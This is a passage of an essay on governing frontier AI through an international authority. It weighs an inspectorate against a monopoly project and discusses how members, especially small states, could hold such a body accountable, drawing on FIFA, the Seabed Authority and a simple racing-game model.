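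Spreading the facilities among countries, as planners proposed for atomic plants in 1946, would give less protection with AI. Anyone who copied the best model would have the most valuable part, wherever the data centres were.

Defenders of a global authority can reply that power over frontier AI would realistically be concentrated without one too, since a few companies and two governments already control most of it. Grant and Keohane rank bodies such as the UN above large companies and powerful states for accountability. Buchanan and Keohane add that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from the same states acting outside it. A small country worried about American or Chinese AI would at least have a vote in a global body, which it does not have in either government.

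This reply is convincing for an inspectorate, which would add a check without removing the existing ones. The companies would still own their models, national courts could still try the companies' managers, and members could close the inspectorate if it went wrong.

The case is much less convincing for a single project with a monopoly. Rival laboratories at least limit one another, and customers and engineers can leave one for another, but a monopoly would end that. FIFA's monopoly let its leaders keep earning money however they behaved, and a monopoly on advanced AI could give its leaders far more than money. The case for one therefore depends on the danger from racing outweighing the danger of concentrating AI development in a single project.

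The objection also applies more strongly to some joint projects than to others. If members pooled only safety research and kept their own laboratories, a corrupt director could waste their money but could not rule them.

### Members who can leave

Somebody would have to discipline even a modest authority, and only the United States and China would have much leverage over it. Gan's example of two racing countries, in which a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each and a race is worth 1.0, can show the difficulty. Suppose an authority supervises the pause, and a country that leaves it restarts the race.

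A country loses 1.5 by leaving, so it will put up with any misconduct that harms it less than that. The authority's leaders know this and can ignore the country's threats to leave over a bribe or a biased appointment. UEFA was in a similar position for years, since a boycott of the World Cup was too drastic a response to the dismissals of 2017.

If one country is so far ahead that it expects 2.3 from going its own way, misconduct that lowers the value of staying by 0.3, to 2.2, is enough to make it leave. Its threats to leave become credible, but it would also leave over an honest ruling that had the same effect. A better alternative outside the authority gives a member more power both to punish abuse and to escape legitimate rules. The American seabed law, for example, puts pressure on a slow institution but also lets companies avoid that institution's environmental standards and its rules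 on sharing the proceeds.

Penalties short of leaving would ease the problem. Members could withhold part of the budget until the authority answered an auditor's findings, or remove a director without ending the agreement. But removal raises a smaller version of the same problem. If dismissal required the consent of both Washington and Beijing, a director who favoured one of them would be safe, but if either could dismiss the director alone, the director would avoid findings against either.

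A single non-renewable term, like those on the World Bank's Inspection Panel, would give overseers one less reason to please the members. Outside judges could decide whether to remove an overseer for proven misconduct. FIFA's ethics committee had neither protection in 2017, when the council it might have investigated replaced the committee's leaders.

Lall's findings suggest that an authority should not rely on such rules alone, since powerful states can lobby and threaten behind the scenes. It would also need allies who would defend it, such as universities, campaign groups and smaller governments. AI companies would be tempting partners because they have the expertise and equipment, but the authority would also have to inspect them. The Seabed Authority's ties to its contractors show how easily such partnerships can become critics' strongest evidence that a regulator has been captured.

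Small countries could not sway the authority or hurt it by leaving, so they and their citizens would need a right to bring complaints, and investigators who could act without the large members' permission. They would also need a way to collect compensation if a model the authority had approved caused harm. The money would have to be set aside in advance, perhaps from a fee on each licence or inspection, because governments gave only about 5 per cent of what the UN sought for Haiti.
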